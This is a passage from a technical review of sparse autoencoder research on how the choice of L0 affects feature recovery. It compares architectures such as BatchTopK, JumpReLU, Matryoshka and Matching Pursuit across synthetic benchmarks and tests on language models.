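The result at an L0 of 4 suggests that the SAE can keep fewer latents active by having the other latents carry some of feature 0, which removes the need for a latent that fires whenever feature 0 is present. At 6 and 8, enough latents can be active without this, and training arrives more or less arbitrarily at one of the many dictionaries that reconstruct the inputs perfectly. In a run where $K$ fell slowly from 10 to 2, the latents for rare features were the worst while $K$ was too high, and those for frequent features broke once $K$ dropped below 5.

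The two experiments differ on how harmful a high L0 is. Many latents survived in the fifty-feature experiment when L0 was 18 against a true value of 11, an excess of 64%. Most did not survive in the twenty-feature experiment, where L0 was 8 against a true value of 5, a similar excess of 60%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say in *Sparse but Wrong* that too low an L0 is "perhaps even worse" than too high an L0. The fifty-feature results support that claim, but the twenty-feature results suggest it is less general.

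The post also describes a way to recover the features without training at the correct L0. The SAE computes its reconstruction twice, once with $K = 4$ and once with $K = 8$, and the loss adds the two errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{4} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{8}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the SAE had a separate latent for feature 0 but still mixed that feature into other latents. With $\lambda = 20$, it learned all the features correctly. Neither an L0 of 4 nor an L0 of 8 worked alone, so the L0 at which an SAE recovers the features can depend on the training loss as well as on the data. An architecture that uses such a loss might do well at settings where plain BatchTopK fails.

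### A correct dictionary with the higher error

Since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso knew the fifty features, they could build a correct SAE by hand and limit it to any L0. At an L0 of 5, it had a mean squared error of 4.88 on 100,000 new inputs. The trained SAE, with its mixed latents, had an error of 2.73, 44% lower. In the twenty-feature post, at an L0 of 4, the correct dictionary had an error of 0.53 and the trained one had an error of 0.42.

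A simple estimate roughly reproduces the figure of 4.88. An average input has 11 active features, each with a magnitude near 1, and the correct dictionary has to leave out the six weakest, which each add about 0.8 to the error, for a total of about 4.8. Mixed latents avoid part of this error. The paper's stated firing probabilities, which fall evenly from 0.345 to 0.05, are slightly inconsistent with a true L0 of 11, because they add up to only 9.9 active features per input. A true L0 of 9.9 would give an error of about 3.8, so the probabilities are more likely to be misstated than the true L0.

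Chanin and Garriga-Alonso repeated the comparison at a range of L0s and drew the usual sparsity-reconstruction curve for each SAE. Below the correct L0 of 11, the trained SAE had lower error than the perfect one, even at an L0 of 1, where its latents had almost nothing to do with the features. Anyone ranking the two by their curves would therefore choose the trained SAE. At 11 the curves coincide. Above 11, the correct dictionary reconstructs the inputs almost perfectly, but a mixed one can do equally well, so the curves cannot be used to tell them apart.

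This is a strong objection to treating lower error as a sign of better latents. It is a weaker objection to comparing the errors of two trained architectures, because neither will reach the best possible error. An architecture can have a higher error for reasons that don't improve its latents, such as the shrinkage caused by an L1 penalty. The experiment shows that reaching the best possible error at a low L0 requires mixing, but not that the trained SAE with the lower error mixes more.

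### Changing L0 during training

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained SAEs on the fifty-feature data while changing the L0 during training. One SAE began at an L0 of 20 and another at 2. In each, the L0 changed linearly to the correct value of 11 over the first 25,000 steps and stayed there for the last 5,000. The SAE that began at 20 learned the correct features, but the one that began at 2 still had many incorrect latents at the end.

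Their explanation is that a low L0 pushes the SAE to learn mixed latents, which form a local minimum that is hard to leave. A high L0 does not create this pressure, so the SAE is less likely to get stuck. However, 5,000 steps is a short time to fix mixed latents, and the SAE that started at an L0 of 2 had also spent much of its earlier training below 11. Longer training at the correct L0 might have fixed more of its latents.

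If the damage does last, two SAEs with the same final L0 may not be comparable. Some methods adjust L0 during training, by changing a penalty or using a controller. If L0 drops too low and then recovers, the SAE may keep mixed latents that can't be detected from its final L0. BatchTopK with a fixed $K$ doesn't have this problem unless $K$ is too low.

### A narrower SAE has a lower correct L0

In the experiments so far, the SAE had a latent for every feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained SAEs with 25 latents on the fifty-feature data, with $K$ from 1 to 20. They predicted that the correct L0 for these SAEs would be 7.6 instead of 11. An SAE that can hold only 25 features lowers its error most by learning the 25 most frequent ones, and on average 7.6 of those are active on an input.

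The SAEs with an L0 near 7.6 had the cleanest latents, and their decoder directions were the least similar to one another. But even these SAEs mixed in some of the rarer features, because they had no latents for those features. This hedging was caused by the SAEs' width, so it remained even though choosing the right L0 had removed the mixing caused by L0.

An L0 suited to one width may therefore be wrong for another. In a comparison of SAEs of widths 25 and 50 on these data, both at an L0 of 11, the wider SAE would be at its correct L0 and the narrower one 45% above its own, so part of any difference between them would come from L0. The nested groups of a Matryoshka SAE also have different widths, so each might have its own correct L0, and a single setting for the whole SAE might not suit them all. These experiments did not include a Matryoshka SAE.

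The value of 7.6 was also unusually easy to predict, because the artificial features differ mainly in how often they are active, which makes their order of usefulness obvious. In a language model, some features may be rare but strong, so it is harder to say which ones a narrow SAE should keep.

### JumpReLU stays near the true L0

JumpReLU has no $K$, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained it on the fifty-feature data with a range of penalty coefficients. They used a training method from Anthropic, in which the penalty on a latent levels off as its activation grows. L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of coefficients instead of falling steadily as the coefficient rose, and the decoder directions were again least similar near that value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso credit the training method with finding the correct L0 by itself.

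Another explanation, which they do not discuss, is that the artificial data make the correct L0 easy to find. Active features have magnitudes close to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and inactive features have a magnitude of exactly 0, so hardly any values lie between, say, 0.1 and 0.6. As a higher penalty raises a latent's threshold through this gap, the same activations stay above the threshold and L0 hardly changes.

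A language model's features may not have such a gap. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda trained JumpReLU SAEs on GPT-2 Small with three penalty settings, and L0 fell with each increase in the penalty. However, they used a different training method, and three settings are too few to rule out a plateau elsewhere. One could test the explanation on synthetic data by giving the features a wide spread of magnitudes, including many near zero. If the gap causes the plateau, the plateau should shrink.

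### Independent tests on more crowded data

All of these results come from one group and mostly from perpendicular features. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tried a more crowded case. A small network compressed 32 independent features into 8 dimensions, keeping 22 of them and dropping the other 10. Bal then trained L1 and TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the compressed activations and counted a feature as recovered if some latent's decoder direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it. These are averages over three training runs:

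| Architecture | L0 | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| L1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| L1 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 27% |
| TopK | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| L1 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |

Each feature is active on 5% of inputs, so the average input has 1.6 active features, or 1.1 among those the network kept. The L0 of every SAE in the table is therefore too high. As L0 rises, reconstruction improves and recovery falls sharply, which agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. This is unsurprising at an L0 of 9 or more, because any eight independent directions can reconstruct an eight-dimensional activation.

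The table also shows that the choice of L0 can change a comparison of architectures. At an L0 of about 4, TopK recovers clearly more features than L1. At an L0 of 8 or 9, the difference in features recovered is within the variation between runs, although L1's reconstruction error is almost nine times TopK's.

However, TopK recovered every feature at more than twice the true L0, whereas the twenty-feature SAE was slightly damaged at 6 instead of 5. The scoring may explain some of the difference. Bal's measure requires one good match for each feature among 128 latents, ignores latents that match nothing, and is based only on the decoder. When Bal tested a well-trained SAE by intervening on its latents, 2 of its 22 matched latents never fired when their feature was present. Comparisons of decoder directions alone, including those of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, would not detect this.

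Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) object in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that earlier synthetic tests, including Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's, were too easy because they had only about two features per dimension. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's main design, with fifty features, actually has 0.5 features per dimension, and a variant with overlapping features has 1.25. Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. In their simpler setting, each feature is active independently on 0.625% of inputs, giving a true L0 of 20. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true values, which the earlier experiments suggested should be enough to recover the features.

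BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 features at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.8. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none. All three still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

Crowding is a more likely cause of the failures than correlation, which is ruled out because these features were independent. With so many overlapping directions, inactive features also get high scores. A rough calculation, not from the paper, suggests that scoring each input against the true directions would put around fifty inactive features above 1, a typical score for an active one, when only 20 features are active. Setting the correct L0 is then of limited help, because the encoder can't easily identify which latents should fire. TopK still found the directions despite the same difficulty. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its stricter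 limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

The success of TopK seems to conflict with the argument from Theorem F.2 that TopK should mix features even at the true L0. The theorem's condition holds here, because about 44% of the inputs have more than 20 active features. TopK's latents may still mix features, since a latent passes the 0.8 threshold even if it contains 0.75 parts of other features to one part of its own. But the result contradicts any simple expectation that BatchTopK will recover more features than TopK when both have the true L0. Korznikov and colleagues trained only at the true L0, so their results don't show whether BatchTopK would have done better at another value.

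The theoretical paper *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a related problem. An SAE learns to reconstruct the activation, in which features overlap, rather than to recover the underlying features. The paper derives the gap between these two goals, which depends on how much the feature directions overlap and vanishes when features are extremely sparse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used perpendicular features, which have no such gap, so their mixed latents must come from the limit on L0. Reconstruction can therefore be misleading for at least two separate reasons.

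### Objections in the comments, and what the designs assume

One reader of *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* asked what an SAE should aim for if a model has almost infinitely many features, each rarer than the last. The reader later withdrew the question, saying it had confused L0 with width. The author also distinguished the two, replying that an SAE would need endless latents to cover endless features, but that only a limited number of features should be active on any one input.

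Korznikov and colleagues also ran a synthetic setting in which the 3,200 features had very unequal frequencies, with a long tail of rare ones. They again matched the true L0 of 20. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three designs recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. By the paper's stated frequencies, the most frequent 8% of features account for more than half of all activations. The correct L0 for an SAE that learns only those features may not be 20. By the reasoning Chanin and Garriga-Alonso apply to narrow SAEs, it would be closer to 11, even though the SAE has a latent for every feature.

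The same reader asked whether the extra features at a high L0 might be dead latents. The author replied that there were no extra features, because every SAE in the post had 20 latents. In earlier experiments with more latents than features, some of the spare latents died, while others duplicated existing latents or represented combinations, such as a "red triangle" latent alongside "red" and "triangle".

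The author also claimed that getting L0 right "should always improve things" and involves no trade-off with feature absorption. The small experiments do not test this, because their features form no hierarchy, and the twenty-feature post varies the features' magnitudes to prevent absorption. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso added hierarchies in their later benchmark, *SynthSAEBench*.

These experiments also assume, more basically, that the features exist. In all of them, the researchers built every input from a list of directions they had chosen, so a true L0 exists by construction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they considered only linear features, and reply that SAEs can fail even without nonlinear ones. That is a fair defence of their claim that a low L0 does harm, but it does not support the claim that a correct L0 exists, which is in doubt if some concepts span several dimensions.

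## Five architectures compared on a large synthetic benchmark

*SynthSAEBench* also makes its inputs from chosen features, but it uses thousands instead of dozens. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call it a lower-bound test because an architecture that fails when the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly is unlikely to work on a language model. However, an architecture could do well on this benchmark and still fail on real activations.

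### How the benchmark builds an activation

The standard model has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, about 21 per dimension. The feature directions are random, with a small adjustment to reduce overlap. The average feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. The firing probabilities follow a power law, from 0.4 for the most frequent feature to 0.0005 for the rarest.

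For each input, the generator draws a normally distributed number $g_i$ for every feature and switches feature $i$ on if

$$g_i > \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the feature's firing probability and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The threshold is 0.25 for a probability of 0.4 and 3.29 for a probability of 0.0005. The $g_i$ are correlated, so some features tend to pass their thresholds together. These correlations are weak. The published settings imply a typical correlation of about 0.05 in either direction between two of the $g_i$, whereas the five-feature experiment used correlations of 0.4 between the features themselves.

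A hierarchy adds much stronger dependence between features. It has 128 trees, each with 85 features (a root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren). A child can be active only when its parent is, and two siblings can never be active together, just as an animal cannot be both a dog and a bird. These rules remove some activations, so the generator raises the firing probabilities beforehand to roughly compensate. Active features have average magnitudes between 4 and 5, and a child's magnitude scales with its parent's. The input is the sum of the active features plus a small constant vector.

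On average, 34 of the benchmark's features are active at once. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably have fewer latents than the model has features. If we count only the 4,096 most frequent features, the average is about 25, according to the benchmark's documentation by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. By their earlier argument about narrow SAEs, the correct L0 for this SAE should be about 25 rather than 34.

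### Explained variance, MCC and F1

Explained variance measures reconstruction:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2\big]}{\text{Var}(x)}$$

It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that always outputs the average activation.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures whether the decoder directions are right. An algorithm pairs latents with features one to one so that the total absolute cosine similarity is as high as possible, and MCC is the average over the pairs:

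$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(h, N)} \sum_{(i,j)} \lvert w_j \cdot f_i \rvert$$

Here $h$ is the number of latents, $N$ the number of features, $w_j$ a decoder direction and $f_i$ a feature direction, both of unit length. An MCC of 0.79 corresponds to an angle of about 38 degrees between a latent and its feature. Random directions would score around 0.15.

F1 measures whether latents fire at the right times. It treats each latent as a detector for the feature closest to its decoder direction. Precision is the share of the latent's activations on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. F1 combines them:

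$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a feature is active on 100 inputs, and its latent fires on 90 of those and on 60 others. Precision is 90/150 = 0.6, recall is 0.9, and F1 is 0.72. The benchmark reports the average F1 over all latents.

### Results at an L0 of 20 and 25

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs at L0s from 15 to 45, with five random seeds at each setting. Each SAE saw 200 million inputs. A controller steered the L1 and JumpReLU SAEs to their target L0. The documentation gives exact averages for two of the L0s:

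| Architecture | Explained variance, L0 20 | L0 25 | MCC, L0 20 | L0 25 | F1, L0 20 | L0 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Pursuit | 0.827 | 0.835 | 0.675 | 0.693 | 0.444 | 0.446 |
| JumpReLU | 0.791 | 0.795 | 0.743 | 0.753 | 0.824 | 0.732 |
| BatchTopK | 0.789 | 0.792 | 0.753 | 0.757 | 0.818 | 0.732 |
| Matryoshka | 0.770 | 0.779 | 0.746 | 0.793 | 0.860 | 0.879 |
| L1 | 0.750 | 0.765 | 0.583 | 0.604 | 0.578 | 0.556 |

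The standard deviation between seeds is below 0.005 for every figure in the table, so most of the differences are much larger than the noise. Matching Pursuit reconstructs best but has the worst F1. Matryoshka ranks fourth of the five on reconstruction, ahead of only L1, but has the best F1 at both settings and the best MCC at an L0 of 25.

Even Matryoshka's F1 peaks at only about 0.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained logistic regression probes, which are linear classifiers that learn from labels, to detect the 4,096 most frequent features. The probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, so a linear detector can identify these features accurately. This is consistent with a rough calculation in which overlap from 34 active features adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.9 to any one direction, well below an active feature's magnitude of 4 or 5. Overlap was a much bigger obstacle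 in the more crowded test by Korznikov and colleagues.

However, thresholds explain part of the gap between SAEs and probes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned each probe's threshold to maximise its F1, whereas training and the choice of L0 determine an SAE latent's threshold.

### Matching Pursuit fits the overlap between features

To find out why Matching Pursuit reconstructs so well, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping L0 at 25. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between features. As overlap increased, explained variance fell for the other four architectures but rose for Matching Pursuit, while Matching Pursuit's MCC and F1 fell.

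They think this happens because Matching Pursuit overfits to superposition noise. Its encoder selects latents one at a time, so it can pick ones that line up with accidental overlaps, which lowers the error without identifying the features that made the input. A standard encoder has less freedom to do this. The latents of the Matching Pursuit SAEs are also more repetitive. At an L0 of 20, the number of different features they match is 76% of the number of latents, compared with 98% for BatchTopK.

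Matching Pursuit also lacks a decoder bias, which may add to the problem. The other architectures have one, and the calculation after Theorem F.2 suggested that a bias removes the incentive to mix features that merely co-occur. However, the theorem covers a different encoder, and nobody has tested whether a bias would help Matching Pursuit. A low L0 is a less likely cause, because F1 barely changes between L0 values of 20 and 25.

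### Why Matryoshka leads, and where it does not

At an L0 of 20, BatchTopK has a slightly higher MCC than Matryoshka. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute Matryoshka's decline at low L0 to dead latents, which become more common in both architectures at an L0 of 15, especially in Matryoshka. Most of these latents still fire occasionally, but too rarely to learn much. The usual auxiliary loss trains dead latents to reconstruct what the whole SAE misses. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead gave each nested group its own auxiliary loss, which left fewer dead latents and improved the scores, especially at low L0. Matryoshka's result at any given L0 therefore depends partly on how well its training is tuned.

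The benchmark also suits Matryoshka unusually well. The generator assigns the most frequent features to the trees first, starting with the roots, so the 4,096 most frequent features all belong to a hierarchy. Matryoshka's smallest group has 128 latents, the same as the number of roots. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried a deeper hierarchy and Matryoshka still led on MCC and F1, but the deeper hierarchy also had 128 roots. A test with a different number of roots, or with many frequent features outside the hierarchy, would show how much of the lead depends on this match.

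Korznikov and colleagues got a different ranking on the same benchmark. They used the training settings from their own synthetic experiments and measured the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS) between true and learned features, which does not require one-to-one pairs:

| Architecture | MMCS, $K = 20$ | MMCS, $K = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
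| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka came last at both settings. TopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso left out of their comparison, came first by a wide margin. BatchTopK scored 0.322, far below the MCC of 0.753 that they report for it at the same L0. The difference in measures probably doesn't explain this gap, because dropping the one-to-one requirement can only raise the average over a given set of directions. Differences in width or training settings are more likely causes. Until someone runs all six architectures under the same training conditions, the claim that Matryoshka is best on this benchmark holds only for Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's setup.

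### F1 and MCC are highest at different L0s

As L0 rises, recall goes up and precision goes down in all five architectures, because latents catch more of their features' occurrences but also fire more often when the feature is absent. Small changes in L0 can matter a lot because most features are rare. An SAE with a perfect latent for each of the 4,096 most frequent features would have an L0 of 25. If its L0 rose to 29, the average latent would fire falsely on about one input in a thousand. The average feature is active on only 0.6% of inputs, so precision would fall to about 0.86 and F1 to about 0.93.

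Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, plots both measures against L0 for 35 SAEs, one for each of the five architectures at each of seven L0s from 15 to 45. F1 falls steadily with L0 for L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matching Pursuit. For Matryoshka it peaks at an L0 of about 25 to 30. MCC rises gently or levels off in every architecture. (The averages over five seeds do not show the fall for Matching Pursuit between 20 and 25, where its F1 is flat.)

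Chanin attributes the difference to what the measures penalise. F1 counts every false activation against a latent, so it drops once L0 exceeds the rate at which features occur. MCC depends only on decoder directions, so it does not penalise extra activations. This account is correct but incomplete, because it does not explain why F1 is already falling between an L0 of 15 and 20, when the features that fit in the SAE have a true L0 of 25.

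Feature absorption may explain the early fall, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give it as the reason some architectures do better at an L0 of 20. When specialised latents fire in place of general ones, an SAE needs fewer active latents than there are features, and the extra latents that a higher L0 forces it to use are more likely to be false positives. Matryoshka's nested loss reduces absorption, so a Matryoshka SAE can use close to the full 25 latents. This explanation fits where Matryoshka peaks, but nobody has tested it by measuring absorption across the sweep.

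The way the benchmark averages F1 probably contributes too. It weights every latent equally, however often the latent's feature occurs. A latent for a feature active on 40% of inputs adds as much to L0 as 80 latents for features active on 0.5%, but has one eightieth of their combined effect on the average. An SAE can therefore greatly reduce its L0 with little loss of F1 by missing the most common features. Weighting each latent by its feature's frequency would make very low L0s look worse.

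The MCC results are harder to reconcile with the idea of a correct L0. In the small experiments, too high an L0 damaged decoder directions, which should lower MCC. On the benchmark, MCC does not fall even at an L0 of 45, almost twice the supposedly correct value of 25. Korznikov and colleagues also found higher similarity at $K = 100$ than at $K = 20$ for all four of their architectures, although with only two settings they could have missed a peak in between. This may depend on the data. Chanin reports that on a variant whose features fire half as often, MCC no longer moves in one direction as L0 rises. In the standard model, however, decoder directions give little evidence that 25 is the correct L0.

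One reason may be that the SAE's narrow width already causes so much mixing that the effect of L0 is hard to see. A hand-built SAE whose decoder directions are the 4,096 most frequent features has an MCC of 1. But *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026), a follow-up from the benchmark's creators, reports that a decoder of that width trained on the true feature activations reached only about 0.87. Hedging caused by the narrow width therefore keeps MCC well below 1 even when the latents fire perfectly.

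The same post describes how Claude, Anthropic's language model, modified the Matryoshka SAE in a largely autonomous series of experiments, raising F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. One change was to start training with a high $K$ and lower it gradually, which agrees with the earlier finding that SAEs recover better from an L0 that is too high than from one that is too low. Another was to let the encoder correct its first estimate once. More than three corrections raised explained variance but made the latents worse, much like Matching Pursuit. The author suspects that Claude over-optimised for this one synthetic model, and early results on language models were mixed. In the comments, a reader reports an F1 of 0.989 from a method that switches off active latents whose removal would not hurt reconstruction. If that result holds up, much of the shortfall in F1 came from false activations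 that can be removed after training, and detection can use a different L0 from training.

### How the choice of L0 changes the comparison

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained every SAE at an L0 of 25 for their experiments on overlap and most of their other variations, which they say seems to be a good setting for most SAEs. Chanin's later plots support this only in part. All five architectures have a higher MCC at 25 than at 20, though the gain is tiny for BatchTopK. On F1, 25 suits Matryoshka but is clearly too high for JumpReLU and BatchTopK, whose scores each fall by about 0.09 between 20 and 25. An L0 of 25 is better described as the theoretical value for this width and a reasonable compromise than as the L0 where most architectures score best.

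The table shows the leading architecture on each measure. The entries for 30 to 45 follow the overall pattern that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report:

| Measure | Low L0 (20) | Middle L0 (25) | High L0 (30–45) | Each at its best L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | Matching Pursuit | Matching Pursuit | Matching Pursuit | Matching Pursuit |
| MCC | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | Matryoshka | Matryoshka |
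| F1 | Matryoshka | Matryoshka | Matryoshka | Matryoshka |

The winner changes only once, but the size of the lead varies much more. On F1, Matryoshka beats JumpReLU by 0.148 at an L0 of 25 but by only 0.036 at 20. The lead is 0.055 if each architecture uses the better of the two settings, and JumpReLU would do better still at 15 if Chanin's plots are right. Comparing both at the theoretically correct L0 of 25 therefore makes Matryoshka's lead look almost three times as large as it does when each is tuned separately. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso partly allow for this in the documentation by publishing results at both 20 and 25, because someone using an SAE can choose the L0 where it performs best.

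The other variations Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried mostly did not change the ranking. When they made features fire more or less often, they scaled L0 by the same factor, and Matryoshka still led on MCC and F1. Stronger correlations raised explained variance for every architecture except Matryoshka and slightly lowered F1, which is expected if SAEs mix correlated features to reduce their error. But when they made feature magnitudes vary much more, L1, which has the worst MCC on the standard model, had the best. They do not know why. They trained every SAE in that test at an L0 of 25, so the result could be due to that setting as much as to the architectures.

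## How scores on language models move with L0

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers cannot compute MCC or the synthetic benchmark's F1 on real activations. They instead use tasks with a known answer, such as finding the latents that respond to a labelled concept or deleting a concept from a classifier. The best L0 for one task can be poor for another.

### A sweep with eight scores

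For *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs and ran eight tests on each. The SAEs covered seven architectures and widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000, on middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. For each architecture and width, they aimed for L0s of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. Architectures with a sparsity penalty did not always hit these targets, and the L0s in the results run up to about 1,000. Earlier researchers had mostly kept L0 between 20 and 200, where they had found latents easiest to interpret.

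Chanin is one of the fifteen authors, but he worked only on the feature absorption score, so the other results are largely independent of his group. The main conclusions come from Gemma 2 2B. The scores that depend on labelled concepts behaved quite differently on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because the smaller model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for these tests.

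### Loss recovered

Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation:

$$\frac{H_0 - H^*}{H_0 - H_{\text{orig}}}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is the loss when the activation is set to zero. If these are 2.5, 2.8 and 10, zeroing the activation raises the loss by 7.5, and the SAE recovers 7.2 of that, or 96%.

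The score rises with L0, as reconstruction quality does, so choosing by this score selects the highest L0 available, even when the latents are meaningless. Karvonen and colleagues used principal component analysis as a baseline. It describes each activation along a new set of perpendicular axes and reconstructs it perfectly, with an L0 about equal to the number of dimensions.

The gaps between architectures also depend on L0. Below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK recovered the most loss, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and L1 SAEs. (Gated SAEs compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. P-annealing SAEs start with an L1 penalty and gradually make it more like a count of active latents.) Between 100 and 500, most of the gaps nearly closed, and only p-annealing and L1 stayed clearly behind.

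Bussmann and colleagues had seen the same convergence in their Matryoshka paper. At an L0 of 40, their Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations and BatchTopK 72%. At larger L0s, the two damaged the model's predictions by about the same small amount, although Matryoshka still reconstructed the activations slightly less well.

### Sparse probing

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept. The researcher picks the $k$ latents whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, then trains a simple classifier on those latents alone.

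In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 113 yes-or-no tasks on Gemma 2 9B, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. They used Gemma Scope, Google's earlier collection of JumpReLU SAEs, and trained each probe on up to 1,024 examples. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes, while SAE width made little difference.

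For the rest of the study, Kantamneni and colleagues used the largest L0 available at each of three widths. The SAE probes still did worse on average than ordinary probes trained on the raw activations. When the researchers used validation data to choose between SAE probes and five ordinary methods, they selected an SAE probe for only 14 of the 113 tasks. They had already picked the most favourable L0s in Google's collection, so a poor choice among those does not explain the result, though an L0 beyond the collection's range might have done better.

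Chanin and Garriga-Alonso applied the same benchmark of over 100 tasks to SAEs they trained over a wider range of L0s. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on 500 million tokens, using three random seeds at each L0, for layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. For both models, probing worked best at an L0 of around 200, just above the point where decoder directions start to become much more similar to one another.

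A peak near 200 could still fit the steady rise on Gemma 2 9B. If most of the released SAEs had L0s below the peak, probing would improve all the way to the top of the range. Kantamneni and colleagues name two of these SAEs, which have L0s of 114 and 193. The agreement between Gemma and Llama is limited evidence for a general value of 200, because the two models' activations are similar in size (2,304 and 2,048 dimensions).

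Other groups have also found that probing improves only up to a point. Gao and colleagues saw this with single latents on their own SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues found that moderate L0s were sometimes best for single-latent probes on 35 tasks, but the scores were noisy and fell in a narrow range. However, the best single-latent probes overall came from L1 SAEs of width 65,000 with L0s above 200. There is thus broader evidence that a peak exists than that it lies at an L0 of 200.

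Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the poor scores at low L0 to latents that mix correlated features. A simpler cause could also contribute. The SAE may have a good latent for the concept, but on many inputs other latents are stronger and use up the limited number that can be active. A probe that relies on the good latent then gets a zero from it.

The decline at high L0 also has two possible causes. The latents may mix features again, as in the synthetic experiments, or the probe may be limited by its fixed $k$, which covers a smaller share of the active latents as L0 rises. With $k = 16$, the probe can use at most 8% of the active latents at an L0 of 200 and under 1% at 2,000. If information about a concept spreads over more latents as L0 rises, the best L0 should be higher for larger $k$. Sweeping $k$ and L0 together would help separate the effect of a fixed $k$ from mixing.

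### JumpReLU and BatchTopK at high L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also compared JumpReLU and BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, this time with a billion training tokens and probes that used 16 latents. The two architectures scored similarly poorly at low L0, and JumpReLU scored higher at high L0. These differences are large relative to the plot's F1 range, but that range is only roughly 0.78 to 0.84.

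They suspect the difference arises because JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent, while BatchTopK has one threshold for all of them. Some latents should probably fire at lower values than others. If so, a shared threshold can make some latents fire too often and others too rarely. A JumpReLU SAE can keep each latent's threshold near the right value, as it seemed to do on synthetic data.

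This account also fits how probing works. An SAE can have a high average L0 because some of its latents fire far too often, while others have sensible thresholds. The probe uses only the 16 most useful latents, so it may still find good ones.

However, the argument assumes that decoder vectors have a fixed length, which is common but not universal. Without that restriction, training could double a latent's encoder weights and bias and halve its decoder vector. The latent would contribute the same amount to the reconstruction when active, but it would need only half its original value to pass the shared threshold. Latents in a BatchTopK SAE could therefore have different effective thresholds. One way to test the explanation would be to compare BatchTopK SAEs with fixed and free decoder lengths at high L0.

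The result of the comparison depends on L0. At low L0, probing gives little reason to prefer either architecture. At an L0 of 1,000 or more, which is too high for both, JumpReLU scores clearly higher, but mainly because the excess L0 lowers its scores less.

### Automated interpretability

In automated interpretability, a language model reads text that activates a latent and writes a short description of the latent. A judge model then uses the description to predict which of fourteen other passages activate the latent. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over 1,000 latents.

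Karvonen and colleagues found that lower L0s often improved scores, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' result on simple token patterns. This is probably because latents fire more often at higher L0s. In an SAE of width 65,536, the average latent fires on about one token in 3,300 at an L0 of 20, but on about one in 100 at an L0 of 640. The extra activations are usually weaker and more varied, so a short description covers them less well.

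This result is compatible with the claim that a low L0 makes latents mix features. The test depends only on when a latent fires, and a latent can fire on an easily described set of inputs even if its decoder direction is a mixture. In the two-feature example after Theorem F.1, one of the mixed dictionaries had a latent that fired exactly when both features were present, so a judge could describe that latent perfectly. A high interpretability score at low L0 is therefore weak evidence that the latents match the model's features.

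### Feature absorption

The absorption score uses spelling as its test, for example whether a latent for "starts with S" fails to fire on some words that do. Karvonen and colleagues first train a probe on the raw activations to find the direction for each first letter. They then measure how much of that direction comes from the main first-letter latents and how much from others:

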